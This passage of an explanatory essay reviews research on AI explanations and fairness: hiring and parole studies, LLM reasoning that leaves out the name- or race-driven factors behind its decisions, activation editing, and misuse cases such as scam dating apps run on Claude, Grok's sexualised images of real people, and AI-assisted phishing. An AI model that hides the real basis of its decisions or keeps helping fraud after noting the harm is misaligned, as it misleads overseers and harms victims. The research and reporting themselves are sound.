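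In one test, participants bid on two very similar listings, one from a Black host and one from a white host. Among those without explanations, the median difference between the two bids was zero. Among those with explanations, the median bid for the Black host's room was lower by 3.6% of the budget, or $7.20 out of $200. Over all ten listings, the effect of explanations was smaller, at about 1% of the budget, but still statistically significant. The choice of model mattered more, with a median gap of 8.2% of the budget for the strongly biased model and 0.4% for the other.

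Wang and colleagues think the explanations may have led people to justify the bias as a hidden pattern in the market. Such a pattern existed even among comparable listings, where Black hosts charged $135 on average and white hosts $162. The explanation fully exposed the racial bias, but a participant could also take the colour on "Black" as a tip to bid low and expect to earn more. The Black host would then get less money for a similar room.

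The effect did not last. When participants bid on ten more listings without the AI, the five groups showed no significant differences. Goyal and colleagues misread this experiment when they cite it as evidence that explanations make people's decisions less fair even after the AI is gone. But Wang and colleagues themselves warn that ten listings, with no feedback on which bids had succeeded, may have been too few for people to learn the model's patterns. An employee who works with the same system for years might learn them.

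### Two explanations for the same advice

Explanations can also make people resist a model. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same 14 recommendations from an AI, and eight were right. The six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, with the AI labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

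A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendations. The others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers had trained two models and picked biographies on which the models agreed. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that indicate a person's gender, such as "husband" or, less obviously, "engineering". Both kinds of highlights accurately showed which words a real model had used.

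People rated the model with gendered words less fair than the model with job-related words (2.54 versus 3.53 on a scale from one to five) and overrode it more often. But they did not get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy was between 57% and 60% in all three groups, with no significant differences.

Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers and 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, but people had mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another.

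The gap can shrink even when judgement doesn't improve. As a simplified example, suppose the AI labels 20 women as teachers, but ten of them are professors.

| Reader's behaviour | Women professors called teachers | Women teachers called professors | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides four labels in each group of ten | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Overrides six labels in each group of ten | 4 | 6 | 10 |

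The reader in the second row has noticed the gendered words and become more suspicious of the label "teacher" for women, so fewer women professors miss out on offers of professorships. If an employer most wants to prevent that harm, the change is an improvement, even though the reader makes as many mistakes as before.

The job-related highlights had the opposite effect, widening the gap between men and women for both kinds of mistake, although the recommendations were the same and the highlighted words looked reasonable. People became less likely to correct the AI when it mistook a male schoolteacher for a professor. A company that removed gendered words from its model but left the stereotyped mistakes in place could therefore make its decisions less equal while improving its reputation for fairness.

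People overrode the system more often when they thought it was less fair. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. But the balance between helpful and harmful overrides was the same however fair people thought the system was. An employer could therefore use a survey of employees' opinions to estimate roughly how often they override a system, but not whether they override it in the right cases.

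These opinions are also easy to influence. In his dissertation, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, Schöffer (2023) found that, other things being equal, people thought better of an automated system when they got more information about it. He warns that designers could exploit this to win trust for a bad system.

Lists of influential factors may be a poor way to help people decide when to override an AI. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared them with explanations that present similar past cases. Lists of factors made people rely on the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Examples made people rely on it more when it was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong. The study measured accuracy, not fairness, but it is relevant because Schoeffer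 and colleagues' participants failed to find the right cases to override. According to Goyal and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Dodge and others also found that comparisons with similar cases helped people notice when a model treated some cases less fairly than others.

### Following biased advice that comes without reasons

People may follow a biased system just as readily when it gives no explanation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for job interviews. Each list contained five men: two white and two from one other racial group, all about equally qualified, and a fifth who was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable man had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

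Without advice, people favoured the white candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the two white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI's bias was milder, people followed it almost exactly, favouring white candidates 75% of the time when the AI did so 74% of the time.

The AI's advice influenced even people who called it poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these people were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without advice. People who took a test of unconscious associations before choosing selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13% more often, which suggests the test helped a little, but none of the detailed comparisons was statistically significant.

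The experiment shows that a human reviewer alone is weak protection. Most employers seem to rely on one, since only 21% of companies in a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite rejected applicants without human review. The experiment did not test explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped or done further harm.

The study's design probably makes people look more gullible than they are. The candidates were nearly equal, so following an AI's recommendation was a sensible way to break the tie. Each participant also saw the extreme bias only once, and two white names at the top of one list are no evidence of discrimination. An explanation of that single recommendation might have looked harmless too.

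Real recruiters may behave differently from people in a short online task. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender fairness of recruiting by people, by AI and by both together at Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can choose whether to use the recommended candidates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

### A parole study with the opposite result

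Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that a different kind of explanation did make people fairer. They showed people a chart of the AI's bias instead of the reasons for one recommendation. A red line marked how strongly the AI favoured one racial group over another, and bars showed how much each factor contributed to that bias. The chart resembles the disclosures that Goyal and colleagues tested, so an improvement in fairness would be plausible.

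The 48 participants, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had copied each history across races and sexes, so that Black and white candidates had equally serious records and reoffended equally often. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with advice from an AI, and some with both the advice and a bias chart.

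Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. On average, this gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly.

But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. An absolute gap cannot be negative, so chance errors do not cancel out when the researchers average it over many people. The fewer decisions each person makes, the larger the average gap, even if nobody is biased.

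Take an unbiased participant who has a 60% chance of getting any case right. When she decides alone, she judges four Black and four white candidates. The chance that she gets exactly k of the four right in either group is

C(4, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(4−k),

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of four. This gives 2.6% for none right, 15.4% for one, 34.6% for two, 34.6% for three and 13.0% for all four. Combining the two groups gives the possible gaps:

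| Difference in right answers | Gap in accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 28.0% |
| 1 | 25 points | 44.2% |
| 2 | 50 points | 21.3% |
| 3 | 75 points | 5.8% |
| 4 | 100 points | 0.7% |

Multiplying each gap by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 26.7 points. This participant has no bias at all, yet her expected gap is almost exactly the one that Daish and colleagues measured. The same calculation with eight and 16 candidates from each group covers the other conditions:

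| Condition | Decisions | Expected from chance | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and bias charts | 32 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone would therefore cut the gap roughly in half between the first condition and the last. The reported gaps with advice and with charts are two or three points lower than the estimate, which might be a small real improvement. But the design also makes small gaps more likely than the simple calculation assumes. The AI's advice was right for exactly half the candidates in each group, so a participant who always followed it would have had a gap of zero. A participant who denied parole to everyone would also have had a gap of zero.

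Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the differing numbers of decisions introduced no significant variability. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, which assumes only that people are right about 60% of the time and that their answers are independent.

The other measures of fairness have the same weakness, often more severely. A participant deciding alone saw only two Black and two white candidates who would not reoffend. Her false positive rate for each group, the share of these people she wrongly kept in prison, could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If an unbiased person made this mistake 40% of the time, the gap between her two rates would still average about 36 points. The reported gap by race was 39.6 points when people decided alone and 17.0 with the charts.

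The study also found that 63% of people's parole denials were correct with the charts, compared with 45% when they decided alone. The 45% figure is odd. Half of the candidates reoffended, so if people were right in 60% of all cases, at least 56% of their denials taken together must have been right. An average of each person's percentage can be lower, for instance if someone who denied nobody parole counts as 0%, which is more likely in eight decisions than in 32. The small number of decisions may therefore explain some of this improvement too.

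The charts could not have helped people correct a biased AI, because the AI's advice was no better or worse for any group. The researchers had produced the charts with a random number generator to keep control of the experiment, so the bias shown in them did not exist. People agreed with the AI about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%). If the charts made people fairer at all, they may have done so by prompting people to watch their own prejudices.

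The researchers could run a better test on their existing data by drawing eight decisions at random from each participant's answers in every condition, with the same mix of candidates, and comparing the gaps again. If the charts work, their advantage should remain. A new experiment could then give everyone the same number of decisions and use an AI with a real bias, so that people who believed the charts would have something to correct.

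## Bias that language models leave out of their written reasoning

Unlike the model behind the charts in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, a language model can write explanations in ordinary sentences. When it screens a résumé, it can write a chain of thought about the candidate's experience and skills before it answers yes or no. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it is also model output, and it may leave out whatever influenced the decision.

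*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two ways a prompt can lead to an answer. The prompt may shape the written reasoning, which then determines the answer, or it may affect the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning. A woman's name on a résumé could therefore sway a model's hiring decision even if its written reasoning mentioned only her work history.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

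Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. Young gave 12 such models multiple-choice questions with added hints and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. In an earlier, similar test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases. These percentages are rough, because three ways of judging the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

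### The paired test

A paired test can detect a hidden influence without anyone reading the reasoning. The tester makes two copies of each application, changes one detail in one of them, and compares the decisions. Economists have long tested human employers this way.

Suppose a tester puts a Black-sounding name on one copy of each of 1,000 résumés and a White-sounding name on the other.

| Model's decision | Résumés |
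|---|---|
| Interview both candidates | 300 |
| Interview only the candidate with the Black-sounding name | 80 |
| Interview only the candidate with the White-sounding name | 20 |
| Interview neither | 600 |

The model interviews 38% of the candidates with Black-sounding names and 32% of the others. The whole gap comes from the 100 résumés with split decisions. If the names made no difference, these should divide about evenly, like coin tosses, and a result as lopsided as 80 to 20 would occur about once in a billion tries. Most researchers use McNemar's test for this comparison. It calculates

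(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two kinds of split decision. Here the result is 59²/100, or 34.8, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The two copies describe the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain why the model decided differently, however sensible its reasons look. But the test can't show which of the 100 decisions the name changed, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. A few résumés might have got different answers even with the same name on both copies.

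A small overall gap can also conceal a large influence on individual decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, with the randomness turned off. Llama-3.1-8B decided differently within 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. The models answered with a single word, so there was no written reasoning to examine.

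### One résumé, two sets of reasons

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet, and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families on paired versions of real résumés with the names and pronouns changed. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. In a simple test, the warnings seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero.

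The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same warnings, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral's gap between Black and White candidates, for example, grew from two points to 11.

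Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

Removing names from résumés doesn't prevent racial bias, because a college can act as a proxy for race. Researchers added an alumni network membership to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models they tested favoured the candidates with ties to the Black colleges.

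When the prompt included details about Meta, requiring the commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated their racial gaps of six to nine points. The gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective. The researchers searched the reasoning from the biased tests for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o read it too. Neither check found race or gender mentioned as a factor.

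Researchers looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. In one test, it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of them.

One of these résumés came from an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both times, it listed the military background and the résumé's format as concerns. For Williams, it wrote that the core skills were "transferable" and that she deserved an interview "despite some format issues". For Baker, it gave the same background and an "outdated resume format" as reasons for rejection.

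A reviewer who saw only one of these texts would have little reason to object. A chain of thought can contribute to a decision and still omit the deciding factor. Here, the name may have changed how much weight Claude gave to the military background, and the reasoning based on that weight may then have determined the answer.

### Searching for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that nobody has thought to test. Their method has five steps:

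1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might affect decisions, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. Another check discards factors whose versions differ in other ways too, which removed 42% of the proposals.
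3. The program drops any factor that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. It runs paired tests on growing samples. The more factors it tests, the stronger the evidence it requires for each. With 50 factors, for instance, the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.1%.
5. It looks at the pairs with split decisions and drops the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.

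The 30% threshold allows for errors by the language model that checks the reasoning, which agreed with human judges 84% of the time. A factor can therefore count as unmentioned even if the reasoning cites it in a quarter of the split decisions. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, without mentioning these preferences in their written reasoning. Similar preferences appeared in the other two tasks, though not in every model. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

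The researchers also found factors they had not been looking for. One model favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Three models approved more loans for applicants with good English, and two favored a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the split decisions. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other.

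Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and leave others to judge whether a shift is unfair. A preference for formal writing might be reasonable when hiring for some jobs, but is harder to defend in loan decisions.

Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases, partly because its responses mention people's backgrounds so often. One racial factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's loan decisions often mentioned an applicant's heritage only to call it irrelevant, and the program counted this as a mention. Such a remark doesn't prove heritage had no effect, so Grok's frequent mentions of background are not evidence that it is fairer.

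To check the method, the researchers told a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It can still miss small effects, and it tests only the factors that a language model proposes.

### Asking for reasons or for fairness

Employers may not be able to fix these problems by prompting a model to explain itself before it decides. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names but with details, such as languages and hobbies, that suggested a person's ethnicity and sex. When they asked for a short explanation before each verdict, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall pattern.

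Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that asking for reasons did not consistently reduce bias in older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. But it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. An employer who wanted transparency and asked for reasons could therefore hire fewer people without treating candidates more equally.

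Telling models to ignore gender didn't work much better. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score Japanese résumés from one to ten. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average than identical candidates with men's names. An explicit instruction to disregard names and gender reduced the difference only to 0.14 points, which was not a significant change. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

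Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference, but the design guaranteed this result because only the names distinguished the men's résumés from the women's. Real résumés contain other clues, as Tan and colleagues showed. Redaction also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

Bias can also affect the reasons more than the decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions that placed the same applicant either in a mostly white neighbourhood or in one with many minority residents and a similar relative income. Three of the models refused significantly more applications from the minority neighbourhoods. The largest gap was in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods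 and 34.0% of the matching ones from white neighbourhoods.

The fourth model, from the company Mistral, refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application, it gave different reasons. In New York, it cited the vague category "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. Another model cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. Nobody could have found these differences by counting approvals or by reading the reasons for a single refusal.

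A general instruction to be fair made the problem with "Other" more widespread. Without the instruction, the models used "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 comparisons across models, states and groups, and with it they did so in 35. A stricter instruction to disregard the neighbourhood roughly halved one model's gap in refusals, from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but slightly widened another's.

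The study probably overstates the bias a lender would see. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Most of the models also had not seen the prompt format in training, which could have weakened the effect of the fairness instructions.

### Why the results point in different directions

In most of the hiring tests, the models favoured women and Black candidates. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, however, they favoured Chinese and Caucasian men, and in the mortgage study they disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods. Several differences between the studies help explain these mixed results.

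Racial and gender bias can differ between older and newer models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The 13 later models either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender, so these preferences aren't inevitable.

Post-training seems to have caused much of the change. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew two and a half times. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than identical White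 candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than identical candidates without a disability. These differences are relative, so a model that selects 30% of men would select about 34% of women.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the model has to decide. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were more likely to hire women, yet most of them offered women less pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five models estimated higher salaries for men, by 1% to 2.8%. Those résumés also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". The researchers separated the effect of this wording from that of names, titles and pronouns, which accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap wherever they had a detectable effect. An employer that tested only the model's interview decisions would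 miss a bias in pay.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares real applicants instead of identical copies, using about 10,000 applications with the names removed. GPT-4o gave high scores to 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of White applicants and 65.9% of Black applicants. The researchers work for Eightfold, a company whose own hiring model came out ahead in the comparison.

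These figures are consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that GPT-4o favoured Black candidates over otherwise identical White ones. A paired test measures the effect of changing a detail such as the name, but real applicants also differ in experience and education. A model can therefore favour Black-sounding names while its other criteria still exclude more Black applicants, and a comparison of real applicants measures the combined effect of everything in their applications.

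### Editing race and gender inside the model

The best reason for optimism comes from the same study that found no trace of bias in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks located race and gender inside four open models and neutralised them. Their method uses activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it reads a text. For race, it works like this:

1. Run the model on invented texts about Black and White people, and calculate the average activations for each group at every layer.
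2. Subtract one average from the other. The result, after some rescaling, is a direction u along which the model's activations differ by race.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along this direction, and call the midpoint b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged.

The edited activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

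where v · u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose that the White average is at 3 and the Black average at −1, so the midpoint is 1. If a word in a résumé produces an activation at 2.4, the edit moves it down by 1.4. An activation at −0.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end up at 1, so this direction no longer distinguishes them.

The edit brought every measured gap below 2.5 percentage points, and most below one. It also worked on the résumés that hinted at race only through a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This suggests that the models inferred race from the colleges and were not just reacting to their prestige.

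The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most of the models. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2's by 0.5 and the larger Gemma-3's by 1.1. The smaller Gemma-3 lost 3.7 points. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit could also change how many people got interviews. In one realistic test, the smaller Gemma-3 accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit probably also made this model more lenient in general. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower rate would add six points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another six, for a total of 12 points out of the 13.5-point increase.

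Race may also be too complicated for one direction to capture fully. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that models represent race across many internal units, which also respond to related places and languages. A model can treat groups equally in a test even though race could still affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Gemma-3-12B made equal credit decisions for both races, but researchers could reverse some of them by changing how the model represented race internally.

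Karvonen and Marks needed more than an understanding of the model to edit it successfully. They had to judge that race and gender should not count in hiring, which they could not have learned by inspecting its activations. They also needed paired tests to discover the bias and to check that the edit had reduced it.

The edit also required access to the model's internals. An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can't edit the model's activations. The developer could, but would have to know which attributes to look for. The edit covered only race and gender, so it might not reduce the penalty for disabled candidates that Wang and colleagues found.

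## Why explaining a model does not prevent its misuse

Karvonen and Marks could remove race from a model's activations because details in the résumés, such as names and colleges, hinted at it, but a user's prompt may not show the user's purpose.

Suppose Anna maintains software for online shops, and Boris wants to steal customer records from shops that use it. Both give the same file from its public code to a language model and ask it to find security flaws and explain how they work. The model clearly explains a flaw in the login page. Anna fixes the flaw, while Boris uses the same explanation to break into shops that still run the old version.

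The model worked correctly both times. A perfect explanation would show which lines of code the model examined and how it detected the flaw, and it would be the same for Anna and Boris. Researchers use the term "dual use" for help that serves harmless and harmful purposes equally well.

### What an explanation can reveal about purpose

Information theory gives an exact version of this argument. Let U be the user's purpose, X everything the model receives (the message, any files and the earlier conversation), and E an explanation of how the model turned X into its answer. The mutual information I(U; X) measures, in bits, how much someone who sees X learns about U on average. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

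The purpose can affect the model only through the input. Once X is fixed, E depends on the model and on any random choices it makes while writing, and neither changes with what the user wants. In symbols, I(U; E | X) = 0. There are two ways to add up what X and E together reveal about U:

I(U; X, E) = I(U; X) + I(U; E | X) = I(U; X)

I(U; X, E) = I(U; E) + I(U; X | E)

The last term cannot be negative, so

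I(U; E) ≤ I(U; X).

The data-processing inequality implies that an explanation of the model's processing holds no more information about the user's purpose than the input does. If people like Anna and people like Boris always send identical requests, neither the input nor the explanation holds any information about that purpose.

Real requests often contain a little information about the user's purpose. Suppose 100 people want to repair software and 100 want to attack it, and that 80 of the repairers and 40 of the attackers also ask for corrected code. Someone who asks for it then has a 67% chance (80/120) of being a repairer, and someone who doesn't has a 75% chance (60/80) of being an attacker. Knowing whether someone asked gives about 0.12 bits of information about their purpose, and explaining the answer cannot improve these odds. If attackers learn that asking for corrected code makes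 them look honest, more of them will ask for it, and this information will disappear.

But the inequality limits only how much information an explanation contains. An explanation can still make that information easier to find. Suppose an investigator has 2,000 pages of conversation, and on page 1,400 the user names a company he plans to extort. A one-line note pointing to that page contains far less information than the full record but is much more useful to her. An explanation might also show that the model had recognised a web address as an imitation of a bank's, which a human reader could easily miss.

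Long conversations and agent tasks also contain much more evidence of purpose than a single question. An agent is a model that carries out a task itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow whose requests to the company's Claude models for supplier searches and price quotes each looked mundane. But he also had Claude write briefings to his director that described the work as a way to evade European trade controls, which made the purpose of the price quotes clear.

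### The context a model lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may just tell an employee that a deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. The text itself is harmless, and the model that writes it has no access to the attachment. To prevent all such emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

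They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false would summarise a true news story, and the user could then add misleading context. This gap would be serious, since in research they cite, true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email filters and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still think refusals have some use, and they accept that a model should never produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

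Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both allow for exceptions. In practice, whether a model should refuse a request depends on how much the refusal would burden honest users compared with the harm it would prevent. Refusing to write emails would burden them far too much. But in May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research might contribute to a vaccine, so the filter may have blocked people with good intentions. Anthropic accepts this because the possible harm is so large.

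Agents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks context. In 2024 most people used language models to produce text, which they then used elsewhere. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to register web domains, set up the servers, send phishing emails and check which victims had fallen for them. A model that does all this has access to the harmful link as well as the harmless-looking email. The argument remains strong when the user keeps the harmful part of the work away from the model.

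### Fraud that needs only good conversation

Fraudsters often need only friendly conversation and good translation from a language model. Anthropic describes a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Claude played the characters in about three in four of the profiles. The rest belonged to paid workers, who handled tasks such as live video calls. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of Claude's characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay once they used up their free messages.

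The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed the scheme for making money. An accurate explanation of one affectionate reply would have mentioned the character's description and the user's last message. Missing information was not the only problem, because in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including when users revealed a serious illness.

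OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. Unlike a forged passport, a translation of "I miss you" is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to contact people. The network may have reached hundreds of targets. Its members wrote of victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

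Some members of the network also wrote about workers' debts, detention and escape attempts, so the people typing the requests may have been victims of forced labour. Such a worker may only want to pay off a debt, so even perfect knowledge of that person's wishes would not reveal what the network's owners were doing.

Fraud can also involve useful work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who used AI to expand a fraudulent employment scheme. Much of the help such workers need is programming help that an honest colleague would also ask for.

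The companies chose these cases themselves. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so the cases cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

### Sexual images of real people

An image model that can change a jacket into a raincoat can usually change it into a bikini. Whether the second edit is abusive depends largely on whether the person pictured has agreed to it, which the photograph doesn't show. Narayanan and Kapoor at first listed non-consensual sexual images among the exceptions to their argument, but corrected this when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect consent. They still think that having models refuse to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, because honest users lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails.

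In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, but it also counted images of men and children and images showing any revealing clothing, such as swimwear.

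The process was unusually transparent. Anyone on X could see the request, who had made it and the resulting image. This let journalists and researchers measure the abuse quickly, but it also made the abuse worse, because Grok published each image in the same step that created it.

X reduced the abuse by restricting the tool. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and a week later it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikini images, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

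For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed about 50,000 in which it had made an image. About 3% of these had produced a non-consensual sexual image of a real person. Around 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The 3% is not directly comparable with the January estimates, which covered sexualised images more broadly, but it shows that the abuse continued after X's measures.

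Anyone can download an openly released model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers can then study every part of the model, which they cannot do with most companies' closed models. But users can also adapt it to produce images of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of real people, most of them on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and many of the models' descriptions suggested that they were meant for making sexual images.

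Nobody knows how many abusive images came from these downloads, because each copy could make an unlimited number or none. Civitai and similar sites prohibit such content, but the study found loopholes and weak enforcement. Once someone has a copy of the model on their own computer, the developer can no longer see their requests or withdraw access, however well researchers understand the weights.

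### Software flaws and permission to break in

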